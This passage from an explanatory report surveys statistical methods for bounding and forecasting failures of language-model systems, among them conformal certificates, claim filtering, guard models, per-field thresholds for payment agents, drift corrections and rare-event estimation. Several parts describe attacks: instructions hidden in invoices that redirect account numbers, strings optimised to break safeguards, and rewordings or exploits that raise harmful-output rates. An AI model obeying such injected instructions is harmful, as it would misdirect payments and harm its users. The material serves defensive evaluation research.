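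Because this loss can rise as the threshold tightens, Kotte replaces the simple rule above with a procedure that starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it computes an upper bound on the risk among the released outputs, and it stops at the first threshold where the bound exceeds α. It can certify a threshold whose true risk exceeds α only if it passes the first such threshold it meets, which happens with probability at most δ. It can therefore try many thresholds without correcting for multiple tests.

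The number of certificates depended on how the procedure computed the upper bound. The simplest method, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the average loss on m released examples. With 1,000 released examples and 90% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying a 5% target requires an average loss of about 1.1% or less. Bernstein's inequality uses the measured variance of the losses and gives a smaller margin when they vary little. A third method treats the examples as a series of bets that the risk is below α and certifies a threshold if the winnings grow large enough.

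Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of the 716 configurations (7.1%), Bernstein's 72 (10.1%) and the betting method 80 (11.2%). The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations whose losses varied little, but only eight of the other 628. On the JSON task, configurations could be certified without withholding any outputs, but none could be certified on the Google questions, even at a 20% target.

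The certificates were reliable on fresh data from the same datasets. No certified configuration exceeded its target in the main test, and only one of the betting method's 409 certificates failed across five random splits. By comparison, Kotte found that thresholds chosen by rules of thumb missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

The models earned few certificates mostly because they were often wrong. The 72B model did earn one for news articles at a target of 25%, just above its base risk, but a company that accepts a quarter of its extractions being wrong has little need for a certificate. The models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model has a lower μ and so a lower floor. Better bounds help only slightly, and models tend to be wrong too often to earn a certificate on the tasks where people most want a guarantee.

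### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

A long answer may contain one false statement among twenty true ones, and withholding the whole answer discards the true ones too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed removing only the doubtful parts. A model splits its answer into claims and gives each a confidence score. The system then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the remaining ones into a new answer.

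To set the threshold, people label the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. They then find the highest-scoring false claim in each answer, because the threshold has to be above its score to leave only true claims. The conformal rule sets the threshold high enough to do this for a share 1 − α of the answers. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new answer is true.

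Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The best score came from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how often each claim reappeared. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were entirely correct. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On maths problems, filtering raised the share of entirely correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed only a tenth of the claims.

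Deleting a claim can also change what an answer conveys. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 responded with a list of four people by that name and a note that more information was needed to tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Every statement in it may be true, but the reader no longer learns that the question was ambiguous.

The guarantee also counts an empty answer as correct, since it contains no false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for agents that search Wikipedia before they answer. One of their models was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On questions that people had typed into Google, with a 95% target, the results per 100 questions were roughly as follows:

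| Result | No filter | Filter with a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim has support | 65 | 15 |
| At least one claim lacks support | 35 | 2 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 83 |

By the method's own measure, 98 of the 100 filtered answers are correct. But the filter emptied 83 of them, and about 11% of the 17 answers a user would see contain an unsupported claim. By Kotte's formula, a system with a perfect score could have reached a 5% error rate among its released answers by withholding about 31% of all answers.

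Other settings were less extreme, with 21% to 60% of answers non-empty at the same target. The sample had only 60 questions per dataset, and each model family judged the support for its own claims. With only 30 calibration examples, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, so one overrated claim can empty many answers. A larger calibration set would probably leave fewer answers empty. But *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a similar gap, with full support for only 78.5% and 71.7% of non-empty answers in two comparisons.

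Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore propose reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computing. Spending less on scoring leaves more money for labelling, which the guarantee depends on.

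Deleting claims works worst when they depend on each other, as the steps of a mathematical proof do. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) keeps or rejects whole answers instead. The method multiplies the scores of an answer's claims, so three claims at 0.9 give about 0.73, and returns only complete answers whose product reaches a calibrated threshold. If the model has no such answer, the system abstains. This is in effect the generate-and-check loop with a calibrated threshold. On biographies and maths problems, the method gave the same statistical guarantee as deleting claims, with more useful answers.

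### A certificate about a guard model's verdicts

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a model to label harmful text instead. The system splits an answer into claims as a language model writes it, and a *guard model*, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, checks the answer after each claim. If the guard model flags the answer as unsafe, the system generates the claim again. C-SafeGen then runs the system on a calibration set and computes an upper bound on the system's average risk that holds with probability 1 − δ.

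In this bound, risk means the guard model's own estimate that the answer is unsafe. In the theory, the same guard also determines which claims the system rewrites. The certificate therefore bounds how often the guard will flag text that the system has already revised until the guard stopped flagging it.

The password chatbot's checker had accepted every released reply, so a certificate based on the checker's verdicts would put the risk at zero, even though 16.7% of the released replies to the attacker's prompt were violations.

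Kang and colleagues tested their system on two collections of harmful requests, to which they added strings of text optimised to break the models' safeguards. The measured risk stayed below the bound throughout, and every configuration certified for a 10% target met that target. The system took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 for generating ten answers and keeping the safest. These results support the method's statistics and speed, but they can't show how much harmful text got through, because the tests also used guard models to measure harm. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier.

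The main theorem is also misworded. It suggests that, with high probability, the risk of an individual answer is below the bound, but the proof limits only the average risk.

Developers can keep the method and fix the larger problem by having people label the calibration answers. Harmful answers that the guard misses then count as losses, and the certificate applies to actual harm to the extent that the labels are correct. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) involves the same choice between human and model judgments. In its method, a helpful or cheap model acts alone when it scores one option clearly above the others, and otherwise defers to a more cautious "guardian", which can be a model or a human expert. The guardian's scores define the loss, so the guarantee is only as good as those scores.

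### A separate threshold for each part of a tool call

An average error rate can also hide serious errors within a single action. When the payment agent pays an invoice, it fills in an account number, an amount, a reference and perhaps a message. The agent may use text from the invoice to write the message, but an instruction hidden in the invoice must not change the account number. If a system calibrates one error rate over all these fields, many harmless messages can keep the rate low even if a few payments are stolen.

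*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large this effect can be. If fields with a given role make up a share p of all fields, and the overall violation rate is at most α, the rate for that role can be as high as α/p, because all the violations could fall on it. In the paper's data, *targets*, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of fields, so an overall limit of 1% allows violations in up to about 8% of targets.

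One of their tests came close to the worst case. They set an overall limit of 10% on InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions. The system stayed well within that limit, at 2.9%, but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

They solve this by giving each role its own threshold and limit. A detector scores each field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. The system then applies the conformal rule separately to targets, commands, and each of the other roles. If a field's score is too high, the system rejects the call or restores the field to a trusted value.

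Each role now needs its own calibration examples, and the limit of 1/(n + 1) applies to each. The data contained 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough to certify a rate of 1%. Credentials, such as passwords, can be among the most dangerous fields, but they were much rarer, with at most 22 per calibration set. The lowest certifiable rate for them ranged on average from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands. The pooled group can be certified at 1%, but by the α/p argument that certificate allows a much higher error rate on credentials alone.

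In replays of recorded runs by six models, the separate thresholds cut the share of successful attacks from 39.7% to zero, but they also changed or blocked 30.6% of the harmless fields. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when it restored trusted values. A simpler defence with a fixed threshold let 2.1% of attacks through, with 27.2% of tasks completed under rejection and 32.3% under restoration. Live agents might do better than the replays, because they could make a new plan after a rejection. The guarantee covers only the values in the fields, so it doesn't apply when an agent chooses the wrong tool or leaves out a step.

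The certified rate also depends on how common attacks are, because an untampered field can't count as a violation. In the benchmarks, attackers had tampered with about 85% to 94% of target fields. If forgers tamper with one payment in 1,000, the company meets a 1% limit even when every forgery succeeds, so calibration would let it release everything. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates only on attacked fields, which bounds the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are. A company worried about forged invoices needs both that version and a calibration set with enough forgeries.

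## What happens to a guarantee when conditions change

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, so they apply to new cases only while those cases resemble the calibration set. A difference between the new cases and the calibration set is called *distribution shift*, and it can triple an error rate even if the AI system stays the same.

Suppose the payment company receives two kinds of invoice. Printed invoices are easy, and at the calibrated threshold the system releases a bad payment for 0.5% of them. Handwritten invoices are hard, and the rate is 5.5%. One in ten invoices in the calibration set was handwritten, so the overall rate was

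0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%,

which just met the 1% target. The company then buys a building firm whose suppliers write by hand, and half of its invoices are now handwritten. The system handles each kind exactly as well as before, but the overall rate is now 3%.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested the effect of changing the mix of questions on small models that answered science questions and could abstain. They set one threshold to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%. When the mix stayed the same, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials. After a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions, it exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

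Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions help, because if every group stays within the limit, so does any mix of them. Separate thresholds kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials when the mix was unchanged. But both models answered only 48% of the questions, down from 85% for one and 70% for the other.

### Four kinds of change

A new mix of inputs is the easiest change to deal with, because the company could have calculated the 3% from its old data. Other changes make the old data less useful:

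- A new mix of inputs changes how common each kind of case is, but not the right answer to any of them.
- A new relation between inputs and correct answers makes old labels wrong. If a supplier moves to another bank, an invoice with the old account number was right last month and is wrong today.
- A new model version or prompt can change what the scores mean, so a threshold set on the old scores may be too loose. Salem and colleagues report that recalibrating after a change of prompt can restore their guarantees.
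- A person who chooses inputs to cause failure will look for the cases that the threshold handles worst, and will keep looking after the company recalibrates.

Rahman and colleagues tested how well thresholds work when the attacks change. Their detector looks for overlap between a field in a tool call and untrusted text, so they removed the attackers' exact wording from that text. The detector had rated a tampered recipient or account as more suspicious than a clean one 76% of the time, but this fell to 39%, which is worse than guessing. A simple fixed threshold then let attackers control 4.8% of these fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating their own method on the new attacks restored the guarantee and cut the average to 0.04%, but it didn't improve the detector, and the method blocked or changed 84% of the harmless fields.

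Changing the tools did less damage. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three groups of tasks and tested on a fourth with different tools. Separate thresholds for each role stayed within the 2% limit in all 24 combinations of model and task group, while a single conformal threshold did so in 12. The researchers describe this as an observed result, not a guarantee, because the new tools break the assumption behind the proof.

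### Reweighting the calibration examples

If only the mix has changed, the company can correct for it without labelling anything new. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight equal to

w(x) = (how common inputs like x are now) / (how common they were in the calibration set).

Handwritten invoices rose from 10% to 50% of the total, so each one gets a weight of 5. Printed ones fell from 90% to 50%, so each gets a weight of about 0.56. The weighted calibration set shows the true error rate of 3%, so the company can see it needs a stricter threshold.

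Weighting the calibration examples works only if the relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged. The calibration set must also contain every kind of input that the system now receives, because weighting cannot make up for missing kinds.

Unequal weights also make the data less informative. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw². If the company has 1,000 calibration examples, 100 of them handwritten, the effective number is only about 360.

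The company also has to know the weights or estimate them well. It can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Their target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the predicted ranges should contain the true value. Coverage was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights raised it back to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

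That was a favourable test, because each input had only five numbers and the researchers created the shift with a simple formula. Invoices and prompts vary in far more ways, which makes the ratio hard to estimate. One solution is to weight by a simple feature, such as whether the invoice is handwritten. This is valid if the invoices within each group are otherwise the same as before.

### A bound for slow drift

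Often nobody knows exactly what has changed, but recent cases are probably more relevant than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the user give older examples less weight, and they prove how much coverage a shift can cost. Their bound uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If the cases are independent, and dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new case, the loss of coverage is at most

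2 × (the sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + the sum of wᵢ).

Suppose the company's invoices drift by one percentage point a month, so that invoices from k months ago are a distance of 0.01k from today's. With equal weights on the past twelve months, the average distance is 0.065, and a 90% guarantee could fall to about 77%. If the company instead halves the weight with each month of age, the average distance is about 0.02 and the guarantee falls to about 86%, but this again reduces the effective number of examples.

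The user has to set the weights without looking at the data. Unlike the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues, these require no knowledge of how the inputs changed, and the full guarantee still holds if nothing changed. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of the weighted method stayed close to it.

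But the company can't calculate the distances from its data, so it has to assume that they are small. The bound gives little information about large shifts. Rahman and colleagues use a related bound, in which the error rate rises by at most the distance. For the handwritten invoices, the distance is 0.4, so the bound allows an error rate of 41%, although the true rate is 3%.

### Moving the threshold after each error

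A company that soon learns whether each decision was right can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. In the supplier example, the agent lists possible suppliers for each invoice, and the list should contain the right one 90% of the time. Let α be the 10% target, and let αₜ be the error rate that the system aims for on invoice t. Let errₜ be 1 if the list misses the right supplier and 0 otherwise. The rule is

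αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ sets the size of the steps. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next lists longer, and a correct list raises it by 0.05 points. The two balance when there are nine correct lists for every miss.

The proof needs no assumption about where the invoices come from. If αₜ falls below 0, the system lists every supplier and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the system lists none and must miss, so αₜ falls. Since αₜ never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1, its steps up and down must nearly cancel, which is possible only if the share of misses approaches 10%. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the number of misses in T invoices differs from 0.1T by at most 181. The share of misses can therefore be off by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 invoices and 1.8 points after 10,000.

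Larger steps let the system react faster but make the lists vary from too long to too short. In a test on share prices, a fixed rule failed to cover the swings in shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed close to 90%.

The rule depends on labels that are correct and arrive quickly. A company may not learn about a fraudulent payment until the real supplier complains weeks later, and by then the system will have counted the payment as a success and loosened the threshold.

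### Why a good average doesn't protect the next case

A system can meet its long-run accuracy target exactly and still be useless. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an example of a system that ignores the data. Applied to the invoices, it would list all forty suppliers for nine of every ten invoices and none for the tenth. It would be right exactly 90% of the time, and anyone could predict that it would get every tenth invoice wrong.

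The adaptive rule can also become too lax after a run of successes. If 1,000 very easy invoices arrive in a row, αₜ rises from 0.1 to 0.6. With a fixed calibration set, the system would then leave the right supplier off the list for about 60% of ordinary invoices. These misses would bring the average miss rate back towards 10%, as the theorem guarantees, but a forger who knew the rule could exploit it by sending the easy invoices first.

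Some of this instability is unavoidable. Even if every list had exactly a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses in a million invoices would typically vary by chance by about 300 in either direction. The bound for the adaptive rule allows only 181, so the rule has to correct for chance as well as for real changes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a rule can let the permitted deviation grow with the square root of the number of cases and still be about as accurate on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction. Any tighter limit on the long-run average forces larger errors in the coverage of individual cases.

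When harm is irreversible, the timing of a miss also matters. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that a long-run guarantee can allow a miss before the resources to correct it are available. If a system misses a payment to a thief in the first week, being accurate for the rest of the year won't recover the money.

*Anytime-valid* methods aim to keep the running error rate within the target at every point in a run. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested one such method on medical and maths questions in several orders, including easy questions before hard ones. The method stayed within the target in every run, while methods with fixed thresholds failed to do so in all ten runs in several settings. In one setting, a conformal threshold with a 5% target had an error rate of 14.6%.

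### Calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another

Kotte tested a more drastic change by calibrating systems on one dataset and using them on another. The systems moved from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to questions people typed into Google. The target was an error rate of 10% among released outputs. A fixed threshold missed it on 14 of 16 transfers, and so did the adaptive rule at each of the seven step sizes Kotte tried. Where the systems met the target, they released almost nothing.

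The models were too inaccurate on the new data. Their base risk was between 40% and 84%, so by the abstention floor even a perfect score would have required withholding 33% to 82% of the outputs. Kotte also tried an anytime-valid monitor with full feedback, which means it received the correct answer even for outputs it had withheld. The monitor never exceeded the target, but it certified none of the 16 transfers and released nothing. On an easier task, extracting fields into a fixed format, it released 65% of the outputs without an error.

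The adaptive results are less reliable than they look, because the update rule in Kotte's paper has the wrong sign. As printed, it makes release easier after an error, the opposite of what Gibbs and Candès proposed. A reversed rule would produce the pattern seen in half of the runs, where the system withheld 10% of its outputs or fewer although 43% to 73% of the released ones were wrong. A corrected rule would probably also miss the target, because it limits errors as a share of all inputs rather than of released outputs. If half of all outputs are wrong and the score can't tell which, the rule would end up releasing one output in five, and half of those would be wrong.

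Kotte argues that full feedback makes a guarantee possible. Without it, a system receives results only for the outputs it releases, and an adversary can make the first released output wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. But the same argument applies to a monitor with full feedback, because it also has to release or withhold each output before it receives the result. The monitor's theorem covers the average over all past cases that scored above a given threshold, including withheld ones, so it doesn't protect the next release from an adversary.

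Adaptation did much better when the change was gradual. Kotte split datasets by their original order, so that later news articles, for example, followed earlier ones. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations (60%), while the adaptive rule missed it in one (4%). This improvement also needs confirming if those runs used the rule as printed. It does fit the theory, because a rule that moves in small steps can follow a small change but can't make an inaccurate model accurate.

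### When a proof no longer describes the system

Distribution shift has no effect on the €10,000 payment limit, and the company can even replace the model without redoing the proof. The guarantee fails when someone changes a part of the system that the proof describes:

- The bank adds a command for paying many invoices at once, and the limit check doesn't recognise it.
- The code stores the limit as 1,000,000 cents, and the bank's interface switches to whole euros. The same comparison now allows a payment of €1,000,000.
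- The company lowers the limit to €5,000 but doesn't update the code, which still correctly enforces the old policy.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed in this way. Its guidance system reused software from Ariane 4, including a step that converted a measure of sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. According to the official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they had reasoned that those values could not grow too large. That was true of sideways speed on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and gained sideways speed much faster. The number overflowed less than 40 seconds into the flight, the main and backup units shut down because both ran the same software, and the rocket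 broke up.

The engineers had relied on an argument about physical limits rather than a formal proof, but a proof with the same assumption would have failed in the same way. The inquiry found that the guidance system's requirements did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so nobody had checked the old reasoning against the new rocket.

A broken hard guarantee can also be harder to notice than a rising error rate. The company can detect the effect of handwritten invoices by labelling a few hundred recent payments. If the limit check stops working, the payments may look normal for months, until the agent drafts an oversized one.

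Developers can make the monitor block every command it doesn't recognise, including the bank's new one, until someone extends the proof. They can also rerun a machine-checked proof whenever their own software changes. Neither measure would catch the switch from cents to euros, because the command keeps its name and the company's code stays the same. To catch that, the company would have to test the bank's interface, for example by sending a small payment and checking how much arrives.

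## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

Ordinary tests can't measure the rate of very rare failures. If a tester runs n independent cases and sees no violations, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs put the upper bound at about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

AI companies do test on this scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's answer from recent ChatGPT conversations and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often its GPT-5 models would show each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer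 than one in 200,000 messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour just below OpenAI's limit could occur about 12,500 times a day.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A system with a violation rate of one in a million might fail every time on one prompt in a million, or once in a million tries on every prompt. In the first case, testers have to find the dangerous prompt, and the developer can then block it. In the second, testers can use any prompt but have to run it about a million times to see a failure, and blocking particular prompts won't help. Real systems usually have a mix of both problems.

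Most safety tests search for dangerous prompts and take only a few answers to each, so they tend to miss rare answers. Angell and colleagues found this for Llama-3.1-8B, as described earlier, and for four other models. The table shows the share of their 313 harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

| Model | Harmful in one answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
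| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five are small open-weight models, so these figures may not hold for the leading commercial ones. Sampling too few answers per request can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer than about 1,000 answers per request, but less safe with more.

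An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63% of the requests if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests, but it could have been less accurate on the other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are a possible source of error.

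### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and still gives a poor estimate of anything much rarer than one in 1,000. With *importance sampling*, testers instead sample answers from a *proposal model*, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model they want to measure. To correct for this, they give each harmful answer a weight that reflects how much less likely the target model was to write it than the proposal model was.

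Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × (the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all k answers).

Suppose a request has only one possible harmful answer, which the target model writes with probability 0.0001 and the proposal model with probability 0.2. Among 500 answers from the proposal model, about 100 will be harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which matches the target model's probability of writing the harmful answer. If the testers had sampled 500 answers from the target model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

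Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Their method also worked for measuring how often models flatter users or make up facts, and it helped most when these failures were rare.

However, the researchers could check their estimates only for the less rare failures. They took reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out every request for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are far below one in 10,000, down to five in a trillion, and 10,000 samples can't show whether those are right. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

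### Kinds of failure that the proposal model misses

Importance sampling estimates are correct on average if the proposal model can write every answer that the target model can. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal model rarely writes some of the harmful answers.

Suppose the request above has a second harmful answer, which the target model writes with probability 0.0003 but the proposal model with probability only 0.00001. The true probability of harm is now 0.0004. In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, the second answer never appears, and the estimate is about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 30, and the estimate jumps to about 0.06, or 150 times the true value. The errors average out over many runs, but a tester who does only one will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, and nothing in the results will show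 the error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They also point out that the weights become less stable as answers get longer, because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the ratio of the two models' probabilities is 1.05 at every token, the weight reaches about 17,000 after 200 tokens.

Researchers tested their own version of importance sampling on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could estimate independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to build the proposal model. But with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates typically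 fell only within a factor of about 16 of the true value, so if the estimate was one in 100 million, the true probability could be anywhere from one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. The two models tested had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method is this efficient for harmful behaviour in a large model.

Liu and colleagues' method does not need a proposal model. The target model writes many answers in parallel. Periodically, a program uses signals from inside the model to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies answers in the higher-risk groups, drops some from the crowded groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

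For example, suppose that two of 100 unfinished answers look more likely than the others to end in harm. Each answer has a weight of 1%. The program replaces the two with 50 copies that split their combined 2% equally, so each copy has a weight of 0.04%. The model then continues each copy separately. If one copy ends in harm, the estimated rate of harm is 0.04%. Ordinary sampling of 100 answers can't give an estimate between zero and 1%.

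Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers, so poor grouping only makes it less precise. Testers can also reuse the same answers if they later change their definition of harm, whereas a proposal model built for the old definition might rarely produce failures that fit the new one.

### The same request in other words

Each of these estimates applies to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Phi-4's rose from about one in a million to 19%. These are the most extreme rewordings, but a user could easily type one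 by chance. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the request in general, and testers also have to look for rare inputs.

Testers can estimate the probability of a rare failure by searching in stages. They score prompts by how close the model's response comes to failure and keep the worst 10%. They then generate variations on those prompts that score at least as badly, and again keep the worst 10%. If a fifth of the prompts cause a failure after three such rounds, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

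Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to find prompts that cause extremely long answers. They tested ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only the models' responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. But the probabilities it estimates are for artificial prompts, which a program assembles from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. The results change depending on which model supplies the vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

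In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that triggered the output, so they returned an estimate of zero. This is the worst kind of error in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Their own method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were treated as much worse.

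### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, don't look for the rarest inputs at all. They measure how close ordinary test prompts come to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest. The method comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It works as follows:

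1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, note the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: log(share) ≈ aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because high scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line. Among n prompts in deployment, the highest score should be close to the one that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

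(Jones and colleagues' printed version of the last formula has a sign error, but it follows from their equation for the line.)

Suppose a company tests 1,000 prompts. The worst causes a violation once in 10,000 tries and the tenth worst once in a million. If the line passes through both points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Probability of a violation on the worst prompt |
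|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

If the company had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would almost certainly have seen no violations and had nothing to extrapolate from.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

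To save compute, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also predicted fairly well how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. But no test extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and a company that tests 1,000 prompts and then answers a billion would have to extrapolate by six.

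### Why the forecast can be too low

The method rests on two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, state explicitly:

- The highest scores must stay close to a straight line all the way to deployment scale.
- The test set must include the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment.

The second assumption fails if the most dangerous kind of prompt is very rare. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a harmful request. A test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and no other extrapolation from them would reveal the dangerous ones.

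Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

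In Jones and colleagues' main test, by contrast, only 34% of the forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests a reason. Chance variation among the ten highest scores tends to push the forecast up, while omitting a kind of prompt from the sample pushes it down. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about each substance from a single instruction, so they probably included few unusual kinds. Real users write a much wider variety of messages, so a developer who uses this forecast should expect it to underestimate the risk.

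### Training a model to fail predictably

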